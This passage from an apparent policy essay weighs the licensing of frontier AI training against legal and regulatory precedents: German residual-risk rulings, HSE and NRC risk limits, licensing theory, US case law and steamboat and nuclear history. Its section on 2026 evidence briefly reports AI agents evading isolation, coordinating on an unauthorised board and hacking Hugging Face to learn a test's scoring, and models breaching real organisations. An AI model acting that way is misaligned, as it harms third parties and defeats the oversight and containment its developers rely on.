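Whether the farmer gains from the risk depends on the alternative. He may well gain compared with a world without advanced AI, but the extra risk does nothing for him if the same AI could be developed a few weeks later behind better security. Hansson's criterion therefore gives the state a better reason to remove avoidable danger than to ban the activity. It also suggests that the state could make the system fairer in other ways, such as by requiring insurance or widening access to the benefits.

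### Residual risk in German law

The leading court ruling on how much danger a citizen must accept is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 officials granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, which runs on plutonium, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The law allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A lower court doubted that parliament could leave such a dangerous matter to so general a rule, and the question went to the Constitutional Court.

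The Constitutional Court upheld the law, holding that the authorities may license a reactor even though nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still where the harm would be more serious. The court also held that all organs of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. In its view, a rule that excluded every danger to citizens' rights would prevent almost any use of technology. All citizens must therefore bear the uncertainty that practical reason cannot exclude, known as the residual risk.

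Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, explains that the court had to protect rights on both sides. The farmer had a right to life and health, and the people who conduct risky research and industry have freedom of research, profession and property. Ardley could make the same point in Germany and add that demanding absolute certainty would be disproportionate.

The farmer's side lost because the constitution did not oblige the state to demand certainty, but the state remained free to be cautious, so the ruling gives developers less than it may seem to. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) recounts that the Kalkar reactor was finished but never operated, because the state government had turned against plutonium technology and refused the operating licence. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every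 nuclear power plant in the country by the end of 2022. According to Kersten, the government's ethics commission thought the accident had changed how people perceived the risks, but not the risks themselves. In 2016 the Constitutional Court accepted the core of the phase-out and required compensation for some of the operators' losses.

In 2010 the court applied its approach to a danger much larger than a reactor accident. A German woman feared that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the earth. Kersten quotes the court as requiring that current science "completely" rule out a disaster of apocalyptic size. The court still found her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (German Federal Constitutional Court, 2010). *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that she could not explain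 coherently how her fears would come about, and that the court relied on overwhelming scientific opinion that the experiments were safe.

A citizen who fears AI would have to meet the same requirement, and a general distrust of computers would not be enough. But if someone described in technical detail how a model might cause mass death, the developer would find it hard to rebut. CERN's physicists could point out that cosmic rays have hit the earth with greater energy for billions of years. AI developers have no such natural experiment to cite, and their scientists disagree about the danger.

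### Official limits on risk

Some regulators have put numbers on the danger that people must accept. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits. People may have to tolerate a risk in the middle region for its benefits, if those responsible have made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls a risk in the bottom region broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further precautions, though companies must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

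For members of the public, the top region covers risks of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and the bottom region covers those below 1 in a million a year. HSE compares the lower figure with the overall risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

These figures measure the danger to one person, so they may not reflect the danger of an accident that kills many people at once. HSE has a separate criterion for such accidents, which it took from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns that this criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites. It also says society considers some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

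The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares a reactor's risk with the risks people already face. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people living nearby face from all other accidents. A plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer from other causes. These limits are roughly 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

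The following calculation applies these limits to AI. It is purely an illustration, and its starting figure is not an estimate of any real danger. Suppose that frontier AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1% of humanity. Each person's risk of dying in it is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 a year.

That is just low enough for HSE to call it broadly acceptable. But 1% of the world's 8.2 billion people is 82 million, so the expected number of deaths is

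82,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 8,200 a year.

The same risk looks trivial to each person but large to a government. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million when comparing the costs and benefits of safety measures. At that value, it would be worth spending up to £8.2 billion a year to remove the risk.

HSE's criterion for large accidents, as written, does not rule out the imagined risk, because 1 in 10,000 a year is below the limit of 1 in 5,000. But HSE set that limit for accidents that kill 50 people or somewhat more, and the imagined disaster kills 82 million. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes about 1 in 8 billion a year, and the imagined risk is about 800,000 times too high. HSE has not endorsed this extrapolation. A legislator who thinks one enormous disaster is worse than the same number of scattered deaths would want an even lower limit.

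| Limit | Threshold per year | Illustrative AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, most a member of the public may face | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times lower |
| HSE, broadly acceptable to an individual | 1 in 1,000,000 | Exactly on the line |
| NRC goal, prompt death near a reactor | About 1 in 2,000,000 | Twice the goal |
| HSE, accident killing 50 or more, as written | 1 in 5,000 | Half the limit |
| HSE, the same limit scaled to 82 million deaths | About 1 in 8 billion | About 800,000 times the limit |

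The result also depends on whether the regulator counts each company's risk separately or adds the risks together. If Ardley and six rivals each impose a risk of just under 1 in a million, each company can say that its own contribution is broadly acceptable, but together they expose everyone to a risk of almost 7 in a million. A regulator that examined one training run at a time would miss this total.

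Regulators can apply a numerical limit only to a risk they can estimate. HSE could put the yearly risk of death from gas in Britain at 1 in 1.51 million because officials had counted the deaths. No AI disaster has killed 1% of humanity, so there are no past cases to count, and no available method can show that the chance of one is below 1 in 8 billion. A legislator who adopted the scaled limit would in practice ban frontier AI until someone could explain why such a disaster was impossible.

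Regulators do not rely on risk estimates alone, even when the estimates are good. HSE took firm action on gas safety although the average risk was close to its broadly acceptable level, partly because some landlords were skipping inexpensive checks and putting their tenants at risk. Britain began to license adventure centres in 1996 after four young people died on a canoeing trip, although the historic risk of death was low. In its guidance on nuclear power, HSE says that the same limits do not apply to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

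### The evidence in late 2026

Until 2026, much of the argument about dangerous AI concerned events that had not happened. In July of that year, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own), the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

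The attack is good evidence of a danger to outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and the agents attacked it without a malicious user telling them to. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates OpenAI's own discovery to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. So a developer may not notice that its own models are harming someone else.

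Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that one of the models published a malicious software package, which then ran on 15 systems. In September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that this was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI is judging its own product, and a reputation for powerful models may help its sales. But a developer that rates its own model as critically dangerous will struggle to argue in court that the state has no reason for concern.

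These incidents damaged computer systems, which is far less serious than the death of 82 million people. The best experiment on one way AI might lead to mass death found little danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

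AI may still have helped the novices in the trial. Those with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate of its effect ranged from a modest hindrance to more than doubling the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar one with the much more capable models of 2026.

Forecasts also give sceptics some support. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), a survey of a panel of experts, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. If the median expert is right, legislators may have decades to prepare for the most extreme dangers. But the institute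 has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need general intelligence.

There is strong evidence that AI models can escape their developers' control and break into other people's computers, and a safety requirement aimed at this danger can rely on documented cases. The evidence that they could soon cause mass death is weaker and more disputed, so a requirement meant to prevent that has to rely on inference.

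### Who bears the burden of proof

Because the evidence is divided, the outcome for Ardley may depend on who bears the burden of proof. The office's order places that burden on the company.

The first precautionary reason for putting the burden on the developer is that if the office wrongly permits a dangerous model, nobody may be able to undo the result, whereas if it wrongly delays a safe one, Ardley can train it later. The developer also chose to create the risk, expects to profit from it and holds most of the evidence. Governments accepted part of this reasoning for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. HSE likewise demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, and does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none.

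Experts can also be wrong. Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that this possibility may be a dominant part of a complex technology's risk for people outside the field. A citizen who hears some scientists call AI safe and others call it dangerous cannot easily tell who is mistaken.

The reply is that delay also kills. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids both an action that might cause disaster and the regulation that might block that action's benefits. About 60 million people die every year. The imagined disaster accounts for 8,200 expected deaths a year, so AI would save more lives than that if it prevented one in every 7,000 current deaths. Deaths from the lack of a treatment count as much as deaths from an accident, though newspapers rarely blame regulators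 for them.

The reply is strongest against long delays. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that Ardley's model would save 10,000 lives a year, and that better security would save 4,100 expected lives a year by halving the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster. Delaying the model by three weeks to install the security would lead to nearly 600 deaths that the model would have prevented, and the extra safety would offset them within two months. A two-year delay would lead to 20,000 such deaths, which the extra safety would take almost five years to offset.

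The state and the developer can share the burden of proof. The CERN case suggests that the state should first give a serious scientific explanation of how the harm could occur and produce whatever evidence exists. There is then a good argument for requiring the developer to respond, because it knows the most about its own model. Under the principle in *Kalkar*, the response should have to be more convincing when the possible harm is worse, but it need not rule out every conceivable failure.

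People on both sides could object to this division. Thierer and others who favour free experiment may say that a clever official can describe a plausible danger from almost any invention, so developers would end up having to refute speculation. That is a reason to insist on expert evidence and to let a court review it. Advocates of precaution may say that a new technology can fail in ways nobody could have described beforehand. Few people, for example, would have predicted in detail that hundreds of isolated agents would organise themselves on a message board. This objection is a reason to accept evidence from similar systems rather than wait for the same accident to happen again.

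On this approach, the office can put the burden on Ardley to address loss of control, because the incidents of 2026 show how it can happen. But the trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against the claim that the model would help novices make viruses, so the office would need newer evidence before it could expect Ardley to disprove that claim. The burden may also shift back over time. HSE accepts that a continued lack of evidence can indicate safety if people have searched thoroughly for the danger, so an office that keeps looking and finds nothing should have to justify its order again.

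## When a right may depend on proof of competence

The office would let Ardley train its model if the company first proved that it could do so safely. States also require drivers, doctors and pilots to show their skill before they start. The fairness of this requirement depends on whether the activity is suitable for licensing and how the state tests applicants.

### Three conditions for a licence

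The best-known general argument for licensing comes from a philosopher who wanted the state to license parents. LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, looked for what licensed activities have in common and found three conditions:

1. the activity can harm other people;
2. doing it safely takes competence;
3. there is a moderately reliable procedure for finding out who is competent.

If an activity meets the first two, LaFollette thinks licensing it is desirable in theory. If it also meets the third, he thinks the state ought to license it, all things considered. He treats the right to do such things as conditional on competence. People have a right to drive only if they are competent, so a state that refuses a licence to an incompetent driver takes away nothing she was entitled to.

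LaFollette moves between two versions of this idea. In the first, a person has the right if she is competent, so an examiner who mistakenly fails a good driver violates her right. In the second, she has the right only once she has demonstrated her competence, so the same mistake does not violate her right. The second version is convenient for the state because whoever designs the test decides who has the right. A developer could reasonably accept the first version and reject the second.

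| Condition | Driver | Surgeon | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it harm others? | Yes, including pedestrians | Yes, mainly patients | Yes, though the worst harms are disputed |
| Does safety take competence? | Yes, and most adults can learn it | Yes, after years of training | Yes, but competence may not be enough |
| Can a test find the competent? | Fairly well | Fairly well, with examinations and supervised practice | Doubtful |

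A frontier developer meets the first condition, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It meets the second at least in part, because securing model weights and containing agents takes skill. But licensing also assumes that a competent applicant will be safe enough. This is reasonable for driving, since good drivers seldom kill anyone. It may not hold for frontier AI, since the agents behind the attack belonged to OpenAI, one of the most experienced developers in the world. If nobody yet knows how to train a kind of model safely, every applicant would fail an accurate test, and the licence would amount to a ban.

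The third condition is the most doubtful. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the dangerous properties of AI models as "murky and contested" and expect them to be hardest to measure during training, when they are likely to arise. Any test for such properties would also be hard to check. LaFollette suggested testing prospective parents and following them for years to see whether their scores predicted abuse, and officials could do the same with millions of drivers. But Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States, which is too few to show whether a good score predicts safety, and the most informative result would be the disaster that the test was meant to prevent.

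LaFollette would accept a less reliable test when an activity could do exceptional harm and the restraint is minor, but he wanted an extremely accurate one when the harm is small and the restraint heavy. On this view, the office could use a fairly crude test to hold Ardley back for three weeks while it improves its security, but would need a much better one to exclude it from the industry permanently.

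This allowance has a limit, because a test that doesn't predict how safely people will act protects nobody, however great the danger. It can even do harm, since people are less careful around someone with a licence.

### Restraint before any harm

Ardley complains that it has hurt nobody, but every learner driver could say the same. Lawyers are usually wary of restraining people for what they might do, and so was LaFollette. But he compared licensing with the preventive detention of people judged insane and dangerous, who lose most of their liberties even if they have committed no crime. Someone refused a licence loses one opportunity and can still vote, speak and do other work. The law also punishes drunk drivers who get home safely, because they put others in danger on the way.

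For a company, the restraint is minor only if it is short. LaFollette thought unsuccessful applicants should be able to reapply easily and repeatedly. If an AI company must wait a year to try again, it may run out of money, or its planned model may become obsolete.

A test will also exclude some applicants who would have been safe. LaFollette cited researchers at Nashville General Hospital, who interviewed parents and put 20% of them in a risk group. After a year, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as in the low-risk group. He took this as a sign that prediction was possible.

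An illustrative calculation shows how many mistakes such a test could make. Suppose that 5% of the families suffered a breakdown, that everyone outside the risk group counted as low risk, and that breakdowns were 4.5 times as common in the risk group. Among 1,000 families, the 200 in the risk group would have about 26 breakdowns and the other 800 would have about 24. A state that refused licences to the whole risk group would prevent roughly half the breakdowns, but about 174 of the 200 people it refused, or 87%, would have raised their children without one.

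LaFollette replied that no licensing test is close to perfect and that people wrongly refused could usually pass at a later attempt. A second attempt helps someone who froze in a driving test, but not someone whose score is high because her parents beat her, since she cannot change her childhood. A fair test should therefore depend mainly on things the applicant can put right. Ardley can replace a weak security system, but it could do nothing about a rule that treated all new companies as dangerous.

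Raising children meets LaFollette's first two conditions at least as well as driving does, yet states let nearly anyone do it. He concluded that states should license parents too, and pointed out that they already investigate people who want to adopt. Most readers reject that conclusion and infer that his three conditions leave something out, such as the intimacy of family life or the cruelty of taking a newborn from its mother to enforce the rule. This is a good reason to doubt that the conditions are always sufficient, but it does little to help Ardley, because a company has no family life to protect and the state can enforce a licence against it with fines and injunctions.

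### Consent and the protection of incumbents

*Libertarianism and Parental Licensing*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, rejects licences for doctors and lawyers but supports them for parents. Consent would explain the difference, because patients choose their doctors but children do not choose their parents. Most of the people a frontier model endangers never chose its developer, so their position is closer to the children's.

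The economist Milton Friedman, the most influential critic of occupational licences, also based his argument on consent. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he distinguished three levels of control. Registration requires people to put their names on a list. Certification lets the state vouch for someone's skill without stopping anyone else from working. Licensing forbids people to do the work without permission. Friedman thought certification could give customers nearly all the benefits of licensing. In his view, patients who know which doctors have passed an examination should be free to choose someone who has not.

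Friedman saw a better argument for licensing where incompetence harms third parties, such as when a physician treats a patient so badly that an epidemic follows. Even the doctor and the patient might agree to a restriction that prevented this. He still found it hard to see when the state should prefer licensing to certification, because he thought certification could satisfy almost every argument for licensing that came from outside the trade. But for a frontier developer, certification leaves much of the danger unaddressed. It would help customers avoid an uncertified model, but it would not protect third parties such as Hugging Face, which was harmed by a test without being a customer.

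Friedman's main objection was that established members of a trade use licences to keep others out. They care intensely about the rules of their own trade, while each customer has only a small stake in them, so legislators hear mostly from the trade. According to figures he quoted, 75% of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. In 1929, none of 18 surveyed states required barbers to attend barber college, but by the time he wrote, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of instruction. Boards also imposed conditions unrelated to skill. A Texas law of 1952 made pharmacists swear that they were not communists.

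The share of American jobs that need a licence rose from about 5% when Friedman wrote to more than 20% later, according to Scientific American's *License to Work*. The Institute for Justice's *Thinkers of Freedom and IJ* reports that funeral directors held five of the seven seats on Oklahoma's funeral board and six of seven on Tennessee's. The institute campaigns against such rules in court and represented the monks who wanted to sell caskets in Louisiana.

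*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some states license and others do not, and estimated that licensing destroyed about 12% of the combined benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation. Its method cannot measure the effect of licensing surgeons, because every state licenses them. There is some evidence that licensing helps in dangerous work. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that early American laws requiring midwives to have licences reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

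Friedman's warning applies to AI because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. If those companies staff the licensing office or write its test, they can make the test easy for themselves and hard for newcomers. Two large companies supported licensing in 2023. A legislature can reduce the danger by barring company staff from the office's board and requiring published reasons for every refusal, but Friedman doubted that any procedure would be enough. He criticised licensing even in medicine, where he thought it was the key to the profession's control over the number of doctors. But a doctor's mistakes mostly harm patients. If an AI developer's mistakes could seriously harm people who don't use its products, that danger may justify a greater loss of competition.

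### Licences owed and licences at discretion

The US Supreme Court accepted a requirement to prove competence in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). The state had made it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate. A doctor could get one by holding a diploma from a reputable medical college, having already practised in the state for ten years, or passing an examination. Dent had practised since 1876, which was not long enough, and the board of health did not consider his Cincinnati college reputable. He kept practising without a certificate, and a court fined him $50.

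Dent's lawyer made much the same complaint as Ardley. He argued that the law presumed his client guilty and made him prove his innocence to an arbitrary board. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a state may require qualifications, however strict, if they suit the profession and people can attain them "by reasonable study or application". It added that the state could raise its requirements as medical knowledge advanced.

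Both parts of this standard apply to the order to Ardley. Requiring protection against theft suits Ardley's work because thieves could use its product to hurt people. The order is attainable if Ardley could meet it by hiring good engineers and spending a reasonable amount on security. But if the office wants certainty that a future model will never escape control, no amount of study would provide that proof.

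A quarter of a century later, in *Smith v. Texas* (1914), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that allowed people to work as freight train conductors only if they had already spent two years as a freight conductor or brakeman. W. W. Smith had worked on railways for 21 years, mostly as an engineer, and nobody claimed that he was unfit. The Court objected that the law gave one class of workers a privilege and left everyone else no way to show their skill. Courts have reviewed economic rules much more leniently since 1937, so the case is weak authority today. But a state would create the same unfairness if it licensed only companies that had already trained a frontier model.

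The West Virginia law provided that the board "shall grant" a certificate to anyone it found qualified. Under a law of this kind, every applicant who meets the standard is entitled to a licence. A discretionary licensing law instead lets an official refuse a qualified applicant because he doubts that she needs the licence, or without giving a reason.

This difference decided the Supreme Court case *New York State Rifle & Pistol Assn., Inc. v. Bruen* (2022). New York gave unrestricted licences to carry a concealed handgun only to people with "proper cause", which meant a special need for self-protection, distinct from the general public's. Two ordinary citizens sued after the state refused them such licences, and the Court struck the rule down. In footnote 9, it added that its reasoning did not suggest that the laws of 43 other states were unconstitutional. Those states must issue a permit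 to anyone who meets set criteria, such as passing a background check or completing a safety course.

The footnote describes acceptable criteria as "narrow, objective, and definite". As quoted in Reason, it also allows applicants to challenge even these permits if long waits or exorbitant fees deny them the right in practice. In *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Wes Moore* (2024), the Fourth Circuit read the footnote in the state's favor, holding that such laws are presumptively constitutional despite some delay.

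Ardley cannot rely on *Bruen* directly. The Court based its decision on the history of gun regulation, nobody has established a constitutional right to train AI models, and footnote 9 discussed laws that were not before the Court. In ordinary trades, American states may even consider whether a new business is needed, as many do before they let someone build a hospital. The footnote is more useful as a comparison. If a permit with objective criteria is compatible with a right listed in the Constitution, it is hard to argue that the same kind of permit is always incompatible with a weaker right to do business.

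The comparison helps the state less if training a model is speech. The requirement that permit standards be "narrow, objective, and definite" comes from *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Black minister who had led a civil rights march without a permit. The city's rules let officials refuse a permit for reasons as vague as decency or convenience. A city may require permits to keep two parades off the same street, but it may not require marchers to prove that they have thought carefully about their opinions. Courts would almost certainly strike down a general competence test for speakers.

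*Shuttlesworth* also shows why discretion is dangerous even when officials claim to be protecting the public. A government that can refuse an AI licence for any reason could deny one to a company whose model criticises the president, or grant one to a company whose owner gave money to the ruling party. Written criteria make such favouritism easier for a court to detect.

Discretion still has some value in a new field. If officials must license any company that meets a fixed list of requirements, they may have to approve one that is plainly unsafe in a way nobody foresaw when writing the list. The worse the available tests are, the more the state will want to rely on officials' judgement, and the less protection applicants will have against its abuse.

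A legislature could give the office some room for judgement without letting it refuse at will. The law might limit the grounds for refusal to safety, set a deadline, and require a written explanation of what the applicant must change. It could allow refusal over a danger not on the list, but only if the office produced evidence that a court could review. Under such a law, Ardley would know what to do next and could challenge the office if it was wrong.

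### A person, a product or a company

A driving test examines a person, drug regulators examine a product, and banking regulators examine an organisation and the people who run it. LaFollette's examples were all individuals, so his argument does not determine which of these an AI regulator should examine.

Testing individuals would miss most of what makes a frontier developer safe or dangerous. An excellent engineer cannot secure a company whose managers refuse to pay for security, and no single employee controls a training run. Proposals have therefore focused on models and companies.

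Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for the company. They object to laws that apply to a model because of a technical property, usually the amount of computing used to train it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They add that the computing used in training is hard to count because it is unclear, for example, whether to include failed runs that had to be restarted or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

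A rule could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous behaviour, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it. Regulators would also need to define what counts as a new model, even though companies constantly adjust and combine existing ones.

Some dangers do not come from the properties of any one model. A rival state might steal a secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together may be able to do what none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, because one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

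The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support this part of their argument, because an examiner who studied only the models might have missed the mistakes the two companies made in running their tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. Small companies would be exempt, and legislators can follow spending more easily than changes in model design. The threshold would determine only which companies are covered. They do not say whether those companies should need a licence, and they describe possible duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

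Companies might try to escape the rule by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. The authors answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Dangerous models that cost little to make are a harder problem for them. A company that could copy a dangerous capability for $200 million would escape the rule altogether. The authors admit they have no very good answer, and warn that strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty.

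Spending is also a poor measure of danger. A company might waste $1 billion on a model that can do very little, while o1-mini was capable despite being small. A law can combine measures, as California's SB 53 does by defining a frontier developer by the computing used to train its models and putting extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Licensing companies also makes it harder to limit officials' discretion. A product test is fairly narrow in scope, but officials judging a whole organisation may consider its managers, finances and internal culture, and could use any of these as an excuse to refuse a company they dislike. However, a licensed company may not need permission for each new model, so officials would have fewer chances to interfere.

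Before a training run, the office has little choice but to examine the company, because Ardley's model does not exist yet. The office can test whether outsiders can break into the servers that will hold the weights, and check who has access to them and how quickly staff could shut down a run. With these checks, it can answer most of its question about theft. The answer to its question about loss of control depends partly on what the finished model is like, so even a very competent company may be unable to give it in advance.

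## What licensing did in five hazardous industries

Steamboats, nuclear reactors, medicines, airliners and offshore oil platforms have all been subject to laws requiring private companies to provide some evidence of safety before operating or selling them. Deaths fell in several of these industries, but other things were changing at the same time. At least one licensing system probably caused deaths by keeping useful products off the market.

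### Steamboats

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Within three months Congress passed the first federal safety law for a private industry, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Owners now had to get an inspector's certificate every six months that their boilers were sound. A federal judge appointed the inspector when an owner applied, and the owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection.

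The law did not specify how inspectors should determine whether a boiler was sound. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent, and that even a careful visual inspection was nearly useless without a pressure test. The law's requirement that crews open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped may have done harm. On most western boats, the pump that fed water to the boiler stopped with the engine, so letting out steam could leave hot metal without water over it. Newspapers of the time blamed the rule for some explosions.

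In the 1838 law, Congress also tried to make owners careful by making them easier to sue. A court had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for most passenger boats. Inspectors now filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. A standard high-pressure boiler could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165 in the test. The law also required boiler iron stamped with its maker and quality, and a water supply that did not depend on the boat's motion. Inspectors examined engineers and pilots and licensed them for a year at a time.

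Each port had two inspectors, one with practical knowledge of hulls and the other of boilers. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, chosen for their expertise, to oversee them. An engineer who satisfied the inspectors was entitled to his licence, because the law said they "shall give" it. If the inspectors refused to certify a boat, they had to give written reasons, and the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector.

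Langlois and his co-authors compared explosions and deaths with the distance people travelled on the western rivers. Their yearly death rates from explosions average about 9.6 per 100 million person-miles for 1845–1852 and about 2.8 for 1853–1860, a fall of roughly 70%. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law.

The 1852 law explains at most part of the fall. By the same figures, the rate of explosions had already dropped by about four-fifths between 1825–1832 and 1845–1852, as boilermakers improved their work and owners adopted better gauges and pumps. Langlois and colleagues allowed for this by projecting the earlier trend forward, and explosions after 1852 were still more than 60% below the projection. But new equipment was spreading just before the law took effect, and a few dozen years of statistics cannot fully separate its effect from the law's. Langlois and colleagues suggest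 that government research may have saved more lives than regulation did. In the 1830s the Treasury paid Philadelphia's Franklin Institute to study explosions, and the institute's researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories about why boilers burst.

The steamboat law required boat owners to buy pumps, lifeboats and extra valves. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that captains, pilots and engineers were petitioning against the law because most boats had not prepared for it. The magazine had no sympathy because it thought every company had had enough time. The law seems to have encouraged invention in at least one area, steam gauges. Inventors obtained about 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before. But officials could also back the wrong device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008)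 describes a conflict over a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced.

Opponents of the laws, mostly Democrats, appealed to the sanctity of private property. The historian John G. Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that Americans had welcomed government help for industry through patents, land and tariffs, but opposed restrictions on owners until exploding steamboats changed their minds.

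Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, doubts that the objection was ever so strong. Burke had reported that owners told Treasury investigators the government had no right to interfere. Mashaw checked the Treasury secretary's letter and found a complaint that owners would not cooperate, but no such claim about rights. In 1832 a House committee questioned whether Congress could dictate how boats were built, but it still proposed a licence for every steamboat. By the time Congress passed the laws of 1838 and 1852, nobody in Congress disputed its power to pass them. Ardley's lawyers could cite the steamboat owners' complaint as similar to their own, but it did not succeed.

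The boiler test worked because a boiler fails when the pressure exceeds what its metal can hold, and an inspector could measure that. The test was also safe, since a weak boiler full of cold water leaks or cracks instead of exploding. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model, and testing one can be dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Nuclear power

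An American company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must show the government that it is qualified and that its design is safe. Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires the applicant to be "technically and financially qualified" for what it proposes to do. Technical qualification covers staff, training and experience. The financial test exists because a company short of money may neglect maintenance. The applicant must also show that its equipment and procedures give reasonable assurance of public safety. The company needs approval before it builds the plant and again before it runs it. The qualification test applies at both stages, though electric utilities need not meet the financial part for an operating licence.

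The Atomic Energy Act says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "shall issue" licences to applicants who meet the Act's conditions. It also forbids a licence that would, in the commission's opinion, endanger national security or public health. A qualified applicant has a much weaker claim to a licence than a steamboat engineer had, because the commissioners' judgement is one of the conditions.

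No radiation release from an American commercial power reactor has demonstrably killed a member of the public, even though a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. It is hard to say how much licensing contributed to this record, since operators had their own reasons to avoid wrecking a plant worth billions of dollars.

The cost is easier to see. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) finds that new requirements multiplied from about 1970 and licences began to take longer. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) estimates that American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost as little as $600 to $900 per kilowatt to build, in 2010 dollars, while those still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. Regulation was only one cause of the increase.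 Construction work also became less productive, and designs changed during construction. The NRC approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, when weak demand for electricity and cheap gas also discouraged buyers. NuScale, which makes small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application for its first design.

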